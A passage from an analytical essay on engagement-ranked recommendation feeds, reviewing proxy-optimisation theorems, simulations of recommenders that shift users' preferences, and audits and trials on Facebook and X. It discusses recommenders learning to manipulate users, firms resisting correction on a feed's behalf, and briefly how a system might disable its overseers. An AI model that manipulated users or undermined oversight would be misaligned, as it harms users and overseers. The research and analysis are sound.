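- a default block on use from midnight to 6am, which again only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during the school day
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Meta must also check ages more thoroughly and accept an independent auditor. Most of these terms reduce exposure, and none requires Meta to optimize the default feed for a different target. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that few users change their default settings and that users dislike chronological feeds. She would have preferred to let users choose topics and people for themselves.

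Some terms get stricter if Meta's competitors agree to similar ones. For example, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. This supports Rosenstein's account, because a company that makes its app less gripping risks losing users to competitors that don't. The guaranteed payment averages $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. A company could treat that as a cost of doing business if engagement earned it more.

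### How much of the intelligence belongs to the firm

If owners cause the harm, the ranking program's ability is a poor measure of how much intelligence the harm required. At TikTok, people recognised a dangerous pattern in what users were watching, designed a safeguard and set up an experiment to measure its effect on use. The old ranking program could do none of this. Russell's "few lines of code" are one part of a system that also includes engineers, analysts, managers and lawyers.

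A company and its feed together have many of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues list for loss of control. The company can plan for next year, work out what a regulator believes and persuade people that the feed is safe, none of which the feed can do alone. The company can also resist correction through appeals and lobbying. Carlsmith's argument that people can contain a system that doesn't resist is therefore less reassuring when the system's owner will resist on its behalf.

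This is consistent with the view that an AI system needs little intelligence to cause harm. A simple program can start a harm that no one planned, as the hospital tool and the pricing simulations suggest. Once people notice the harm, keeping it going usually takes someone who can argue, delay or pay, so the firm's intelligence matters most at that stage.

AI systems may take over some of that work. Rosenstein expects AI to help corporations find loopholes and get round regulations on a scale that was previously impossible. An AI system that chose the target, ran the experiments and drafted the appeals would need to be far more capable than a feed. It would also make the sceptic's distinction between the company and its tool harder to apply. The senators asked TikTok to name every employee who had approved its experiment, and a company might struggle to answer if software had made the decision.

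## How much optimisation and planning a system needs to do harm

Optimisation pressure is how far a process pushes its target, whether by clever search or by many simple trials. A feed can push its target a long way even if nobody at the company is steering it. Some mathematical models help to show how much optimisation pressure it takes to leave people worse off. Others look at whether a system also has to plan ahead to do harm.

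### A feed with four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, the things a person cares about. A state s gives the amount of each one. The person's utility U(s), or overall benefit, rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a constraint function C(s) measures how much a state uses, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, bᵢ.

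The person can't list everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes that matter to them. The machine then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

The paper's first theorem covers a machine that settles in a final state s*. In that state, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level (sₖ* = bₖ). If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, so it would not have settled.

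The second theorem says when this is bad for the person. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider the possible states that are at least that good:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose this set is compact for every u, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then brings utility down to u or below, as long as the lower bound of some attribute the proxy leaves out is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it a machine could fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without such a loss.

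The paper's example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy.

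Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the feed starts out in chronological order, with diverse content and a healthy community but little revenue. These starting values are invented:

| Stage | A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
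| Full optimisation | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first because raising an attribute uses few resources when it is low. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13. Past the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each gain in revenue or engagement. But people end up worse off than they began only in the last stretch, where the proxy rises by 0.14 and utility falls by 1.86. A feed that stopped at 98% of the possible gain in its proxy would still have left people slightly better off than the chronological feed did.

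The final loss here is only about 12%, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require something that can get worse almost indefinitely, such as trust between neighbours, which might turn into hostility and then violence. The theorem doesn't show whether real feeds put anything like that at risk, which is an empirical question.

### Persistence in place of intelligence

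Neither theorem depends on how the machine finds its improvements. Suppose a company runs A/B tests on the feed in the example, and each successful test raises the proxy by 1%. The feed is best for people after about 162 successes. By the 196th, people are worse off than at the start. Each test only compares two numbers, so the last one needs no more intelligence than the first. A cleverer optimiser might reach the same point in five steps instead of 196.

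This is the best theoretical support for the view that little intelligence is enough, but it assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that optimisation continues to the end. Real optimisers often get stuck well before that. A company may run out of ideas to test while the feed is still good for people, so that its lack of ability accidentally protects them. The theorems also give no timescale, so they don't show whether any existing feed has passed its best point.

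Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the machine from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. In the feed example, that would also prevent all improvement, because holding C and D at 7 leaves only 2 of the 100 units, which A and B already use.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is roughly how much utility people get from spending one more unit of resources on it. For the feed, this works out at 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two, so A + B is a good proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four are equal and the designers should stop. If they notice only at (7, 7, 1, 1), they should switch the proxy to C + D.

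The paper proves that optimising a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes improves people's lives, at least at first, provided the machine doesn't waste resources. People can then choose a new proxy and repeat the process. If the machine might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

To use this method, people must act quickly compared with the machine, and the machine must not interfere with them. X's extra weight for friends' replies was a correction of roughly this kind. Designers also need to know which attribute matters most at the moment, but they left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it.

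### Predicting a click and changing a user

The machine in this model changes the world, but it doesn't need to look ahead. Russell makes a stronger claim about feeds in *Human Compatible*. He writes that the way to maximise clicks is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than to show them what they like. People with extreme political views, he adds, tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making people more extreme.

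In an invented example, a video app has ten slots to fill for one user. She has a 30% chance of clicking on any gardening video. Her chance of clicking on an angry political video starts at 20% and rises by 5 percentage points each time she is shown one, up to 60%.

A system that predicts only the next click always picks gardening and gets an expected 3 clicks from the ten slots. A system that considers the whole sequence always picks politics and gets an expected 4.2. It does worse at first, catches up at the fifth video and then pulls ahead, because by then it has changed what she likes.

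Researchers write the difference as a sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the engagement at one step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. If γ is 0, only the next click matters, and researchers call the system myopic. With a larger γ, the system gains by giving up clicks now to get more later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a total reward, can maximise the whole sum. The Q-learning programs in the pricing simulations learn this way.

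If the user's chance of clicking on the first political video were 35% instead of 20%, the myopic system would also pick politics, and her tastes would change in the same way. Planning ahead makes a difference only when the content that changes people is less attractive at first.

### Short-sighted learners that behave as if they planned

It is hard to ensure that a system optimises only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that could score better by changing their users instead of predicting them better. They call an incentive to change users present if doing so would raise the score, revealed if the system would learn to act on it given enough ability and training, and pursued if the system does act on it. In a myopic feed, this incentive may be present but not revealed, because the training method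 keeps the system from learning to act on it.

One experiment used a very simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but adds a full point in the next, so a program that always cooperates does better over time. A program trained to maximise only its current-round score should always defect, and ordinary learning programs nearly always did.

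The researchers then trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy was still trained only to maximise its score in the current round. In large populations, however, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied more often. The selection process produced this foresight without any single program planning ahead.

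Even without selection, a Q-learning program with γ set to 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last choice, so most of its rewards for cooperating came just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit of having cooperated the time before.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a simulated user an article always increased their interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selection among 20 recommenders produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training did, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers built this drift in interests into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase it. Selection increased drift only in recommenders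 that were right more than 60% of the time. Among less accurate ones, it led to less drift than ordinary training. A system may therefore need some skill at prediction before it can benefit from changing people, but a threshold in a toy simulation is weak evidence of where the real one lies.

Real companies make a similar selection when they run several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one people use most, even if every version predicts only the next click. The longer each trial lasts, the more a version's chance of being kept depends on how it has changed its users.

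### Simulated users whose tastes move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) directly compared myopic and far-sighted systems. The simulated users' preferences changed over ten rounds of recommendations, partly according to what the users expected to see next. Users with some preferences also chose more consistently than others, which made them easier to engage. This built Russell's link between predictability and engagement into the simulation.

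Both systems pushed users away from their original tastes, but the far-sighted one pushed much harder and left most users with similar tastes. The researchers scored the same recommendations against users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| System | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
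|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system clearly did best on the usual measure, engagement at the time, but users as they were at the start would have got nothing out of what it showed them. The penalty fixed most of this problem but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that sells advertising would be unlikely to want.

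*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result, in which a standard Q-learning recommender learned to shift simulated users' preferences. Neither simulation shows how often this happens in practice. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they wrote that not all real settings will be like this. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation happens on real platforms.

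Real users who know that a feed is influencing them can also respond by consuming less of it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model this response in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*. In their model, it can prevent or limit unwanted changes of opinion while users still get something out of the platform. This protection depends on users noticing the influence, which is harder when it is slow.

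### An argument that most learning systems are not strategic

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) call misalignment strategic if the system changes the world as part of maximising its reward. They call it agnostic if the damage happens later, as a side effect of using a system that only learned to predict. They argue that most learning systems in use have no way of changing the world to maximise their reward.

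The proof concerns systems that learn from a fixed set of data. For example, a program might learn from a million records of what people clicked on last year. Its predictions can't change those records, so it can reduce its errors only by predicting better, not by making users more predictable. Since changing the world can't reduce its errors during training, training can't teach it to seek such changes.

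The proof is sound, but it has limited bearing on worries about recommendation feeds. One of the paper's examples is Netflix, whose recommendations led to binge viewing. The paper classes this as agnostic and compares it to cows producing methane. It therefore accepts that a system with no strategy can change the habits of millions of people, and says only that this problem is not specific to AI. Readers can take the Netflix example as evidence that this harm required no planning.

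Companies also retrain real feeds on clicks that earlier versions helped to produce, so the training data isn't fixed. The proof may apply to each round of training but not to the whole cycle, especially if the company keeps the versions that do best with live users.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are much more worried about reinforcement learning, and they say that training such a system in the real world is not safe. They think training in a simulator can be acceptable if a person can recognise a bad outcome by watching. In that case the number of simulated runs to check is

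ln(1/ν) ÷ δ

where δ is the highest acceptable share of bad runs and ν is the acceptable chance of being wrong. For δ = 1% and ν = 5%, a reviewer has to watch 300 runs and find nothing wrong. The weak point is the reviewer. The paper imagines a chatbot that learns to make people happy by making them less intelligent, which could take a generation to notice.

### How far ahead real feeds look

Some platforms have used reinforcement learning on live users for years. According to the New Statesman, Google researcher Minmin Chen said in 2019 that a new YouTube algorithm called Reinforce could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The aim was to broaden users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. Chen's remark resembles Russell's description, except that broader tastes should make a person harder to predict.

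Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, fully launched a recommender system that learns to shorten the time before users next open the app (Cai 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*).

The measured gains from looking further ahead vary a great deal, even for the same method. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a two-month test, on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, of a system designed to maximise the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a live-streaming feed, where viewers can buy gifts for the people they watch, the same method raised revenue by 38.64%.

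Most large feeds seem to plan ahead less. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, reports that recommenders usually pick whatever has the highest immediate score. Reinforcement learning remains scarce at the largest scale because there are hundreds of millions of items and trying them out on real users can annoy people. The paper's own system trains in a simulator made from an existing click-prediction model. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

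That system plans only within a session, which ends when the user leaves. It can learn that one video makes the next more appealing, but it gets no reward for changing the user in ways that bring results next month. The system in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also optimises at the level of the session, and it learns only from records of an earlier system's actions. Planning further ahead is difficult because so much else happens between an action and its result. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) calls it "highly challenging" to use reinforcement learning for outcomes that may come days later.

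Pinterest has found a way round the difficulty. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether occasional users will become regular ones. Only about 4% of occasional users did. Saving posts was a good sign, as was following a trail from one image to the next, which the company calls a "rabbit hole". Browsing a lot of content superficially was a bad sign once the researchers controlled for how much people had seen. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for the good signs on its home feed, search results and elsewhere.

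With this method, the ranking model doesn't have to look weeks ahead because analysts do that for it. They work out which user actions today tend to come before regular use, and the model learns to encourage those actions. Testing the model alone would reveal little sign of planning, even though the company is using it to pursue a long-term goal.

None of these gains shows that a system changed what anyone wanted, because people also return to an app more often when it gets better at finding things they already like.

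### The search for evidence of Russell's claim

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) asked for evidence of Russell's claim. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes but doubted that existing ones did, arguing that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like.

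The result in the gardening example depends heavily on the size of the effect. If each political video raised the chance of a later click by 0.1 percentage points instead of 5, the far-sighted system would need about 200 videos to break even. It would also have to detect that effect among everything else that influences what people click on.

Nobody who replied offered direct evidence. One person pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, which would in theory reward a system for changing users. Another mentioned stories of people whose views had become extreme after watching a lot of partisan news. These stories suggest that media can change people, but not that an algorithm learned to change them in order to make them more predictable.

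A simpler explanation, from a user called reallyeli, is that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it. SamClarke replied that it doesn't matter whether the system changes users "intentionally" if changing them is a good way to raise its score. reallyeli suggested dropping the word and asking whether training would produce the same feed even if extreme content did not make people more predictable. If it would, predictability isn't the reason for the feed. reallyeli guessed that training would still produce it, because extreme content gets clicks immediately.

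That account is more plausible for most feeds, since it requires only the myopic ranking that most of them are known to use. It is not much more comforting than Russell's, because the user may end up with the same views either way, but it calls for a different fix. Making a feed myopic would help if it radicalises people by planning too far ahead. But if it does so because extreme content gets clicks today, a myopic feed will do it too, and the company has to change what the feed rewards.

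A feed may still rely on users' predictability without making them more predictable. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and consistent. A feed trained on behaviour will therefore learn most about people's impulses, which it can then appeal to.

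### The bowl of chips

Impulse alone can lead people to engage with things that don't benefit them, even if their preferences never change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

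Their model divides a user into two systems. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, but it can close the app only when system 1 isn't interested. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants, and it uses four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2.
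- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item makes system 1 carry on regardless, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is enjoying itself, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items. The expected benefit S and the expected length T of a visit are

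S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.9, and that at first nothing appeals to system 1. The platform can then change its content in different ways:

| Content | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.929) | 14 | 7 |
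| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (p = 0.833) | 15 | 0 |
| Any more moreish than that | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second row from the third, even though users are better off than before in one and have lost most of the benefit in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits the app. The paper proves that when the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

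Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user then benefits most when p is 0.5, with visits of 11 items and a benefit of 6. Engagement is highest when p is about 0.9, with visits of nearly 19 items and no benefit. As in the four-attribute feed, moderate optimisation helps users, but full optimisation removes the gains.

The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that whatever people do is what they want. A charity that used the same measure could make the same mistake, which weakens the view that greedy companies are the whole problem. But a well-meaning platform would have a reason to ask its users whether they were glad they had stayed.

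The model also limits how much harm the platform can do. System 2 knows what to expect and stays away if a visit isn't worth it, so on average the user is never worse off than if the platform didn't exist. People who underestimate how long they will scroll could end up worse off than without it, but the model doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover addiction, in which past use changes what a person gets out of the next visit.

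### Which harms need planning

A system can cause harm without planning if every step towards the harm immediately raises its score. This happens when a user stays too long, when a feed becomes less diverse to increase revenue, and when a person becomes more extreme by clicking on extreme videos that were tempting from the start. In each case, the system only needs to compare two numbers repeatedly.

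A system needs to look ahead when the harmful course gives it worse results at first, as when a feed shows a user political videos she doesn't yet like. Even a simple program can learn to do this with enough practice. The simulated pricing programs had only a table of past results, but they learned to pass up the quick profit from undercutting a rival because they could play the same game over and over. A feed with billions of sessions also gets plenty of practice, though the effects of any one video on a person's tastes are much harder to detect than a rival's price cut.

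Practice of this kind doesn't help with something a system can try only once. A system that wanted to disable the people overseeing it could not learn how through repeated failure, because they would probably stop it after the first few attempts. Unless it could rehearse elsewhere, it would have to predict the consequences using a model of the world that included those people, which requires the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes.

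## What experiments on engagement-ranked feeds found

Simulated users respond to a feed however their designers program them to, so simulations can't show what feeds do to real people. Researchers have studied real users mainly through audits and randomised trials. An audit compares the posts a ranking program selects with the posts a user would otherwise have seen, to find out what ranking promotes. A randomised trial measures how ranking affects people by changing the feeds of some users, chosen at random, and later comparing those users with the rest. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

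### What ranking promotes

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm picked for each of 806 American users. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each user followed, and the users rated all of the posts in random order. A chronological feed reflects a user's choice of accounts, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds to that choice.

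The table gives each difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings vary. Social scientists often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What users rated | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger in the post, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
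| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Wish to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

The researchers expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions that bring users back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including anger. This was the only one of the researchers' five hypotheses to fail.

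Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so for political posts, the algorithm kept people on the site with material they said they would rather not see. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar result. People were more likely to choose recommendations that matched what they actually wanted than ones that matched what they ideally wanted, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again.

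Milli and colleagues simulated an obvious remedy, ranking by what people say they want, by re-sorting each user's posts, about twenty per person, according to that user's own answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side. The share of posts that attacked the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A feed can therefore become better aligned with its user without becoming better for society. The researchers got a better result by favoring the less hostile of equally wanted posts, but with only about twenty posts per user to choose from, this suggests what a platform could do without testing it.

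The audit covered a single point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too.

### Replies and stated values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X's feed with what people say they care about in general (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds.

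Alignment here is the rank correlation between how important each value is to a user and how prominent it is in the posts. It is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. For posts from accounts people followed, the average was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the values that the algorithm amplified from among those posts, the average was −0.15.

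| Alignment with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the algorithm amplified, repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |

Replies seem to be the reason engagement-ranked feeds show people posts that anger them. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue, and in 2023 X's formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. An angry reply would therefore lead the feed to show more posts like the one that provoked it, which would draw more replies.

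Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this loop causally. Their evidence on replies is also limited. Their engagement data cover 961 reactions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of reactions were replies, which is about 65 replies if that share applies to those 961. The repeat study found slight alignment with Republicans' values, so the safest reading is that the feed was misaligned with Democrats' values and roughly neutral for Republicans'.

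Nikita Bier of X gave better support for the loop. In the post explaining the extra weight X gives to replies to friends, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", 404 Media reported. His statement supports the researchers' explanation for the feed they studied, but the change he described makes their results a poor guide to today's feed.

Some coverage went further than the data. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says users engage more with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, went mostly to posts that matched users' values. It also says the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets smarter, but the study looked at one platform's algorithm and didn't compare it with a more or less capable one.

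Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, measured how far feeds built on people's stated values would differ from X's current ones. They let people set their own priorities and re-ranked 188 feeds to match. The new order had an average correlation of 0.06 with X's order, where 1 means identical. The two feeds put roughly 53% of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

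### Switching the algorithm off

The best-known trial took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta invited adult users through notices at the top of their feeds, and those who agreed filled in up to five surveys. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that a random group then received chronological feeds for three months, while the others kept the usual ranking.

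Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one cut people's time on the platforms by about a fifth. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the algorithm spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with a chronological feed spent 37% more. People with the chronological feed saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

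Guess and colleagues found no significant change in participants' positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation (hostility towards people in the opposing party). The sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a moderate effect over the three months of the experiment would have been detected.

Related trials from the same period had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial with 23,377 users in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third. The cut had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that a cut of around 70% in content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation also had no measurable effect on attitudes. The average user had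 seen little of this content before the cut.

These results count strongly against the view that Facebook's ranking rapidly changes political opinions. However, Meta made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, so the ranking in the comparison group may have been milder than usual. A more basic limitation is that nearly all participants had used the algorithm for years before the trial removed it.

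### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also studied people who had not been using the algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants had chosen the chronological one. The researchers paid people to use one feed or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in running the trial, which 4,965 active American users completed.

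| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched on | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

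Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combines all the questions about policies and current events. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Switching the engagement-ranked feed off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Neither switching the feed on nor switching it off significantly affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or wellbeing.

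The shift occurred even though conservative posts were only slightly more common in the algorithmic feed (17.1%) than in the chronological one (14.6%). Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes, as expected when a feed is ranked by engagement.

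The political effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed. The results apply to active users of one platform in one summer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), several Spanish academics praised the study's methods but warned that the direction of the effect could differ in another country. A feed ranked by engagement will favour whichever side supplies the most engaging political posts.

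### Why both results can be right

The two trials' results seem to conflict because the trials tested partly different things. Meta's trial tested whether removing the algorithm changes people who are used to it. Half of the X trial reproduced Meta's result, and the other half tested the effect of introducing the algorithm to people who weren't used to it.

An algorithm can have a lasting effect if it changes whom people follow. Suppose a woman with a chronological feed follows 100 accounts, none of them run by political activists. She switches to the algorithmic feed, which shows her activists' posts, and she follows six of those activists. When she switches back, their accounts are still in her feed. A trial that begins at this point and compares her with a similar user who kept the algorithm may find no difference, even though the algorithm changed what she reads, because both still read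 the same six activists.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this process in what participants would see in a chronological feed at the end of the trial. Conservative accounts supplied about 24% of posts for those who had switched the algorithm on, compared with about 15% for those who had stayed chronological. There was no significant change among people who switched the algorithm off.

The percentages in the earlier table also fit this explanation. In the three groups that had used the algorithm at some point, 40% or 41% lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 33% in the group that used the chronological feed throughout.

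That pattern could also arise because different kinds of people choose different feeds. Users who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. For example, people who change a default setting might also react more strongly to a new feed. The researchers had data on feed content at the end of the trial from only 599 people, and they didn't separately randomise whom people followed. Lasting follows are therefore a good but unproven explanation of the asymmetry.

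Differences between the platforms may also matter. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and political content, so Facebook's algorithm could have had little effect even on newcomers. An experiment that assigned new users to one feed or the other from their first day, and later switched some of them, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

Meta's settlement with the states gives young users the option of a feed that isn't personalised. If the explanation is right, this option would protect a new user better than it would protect someone who has already spent years following accounts that the algorithm suggested.

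### Moving hostile posts up and down

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, including the amount of news, entertainment and politics. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that targeted only hostile political posts. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

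The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without any changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

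| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

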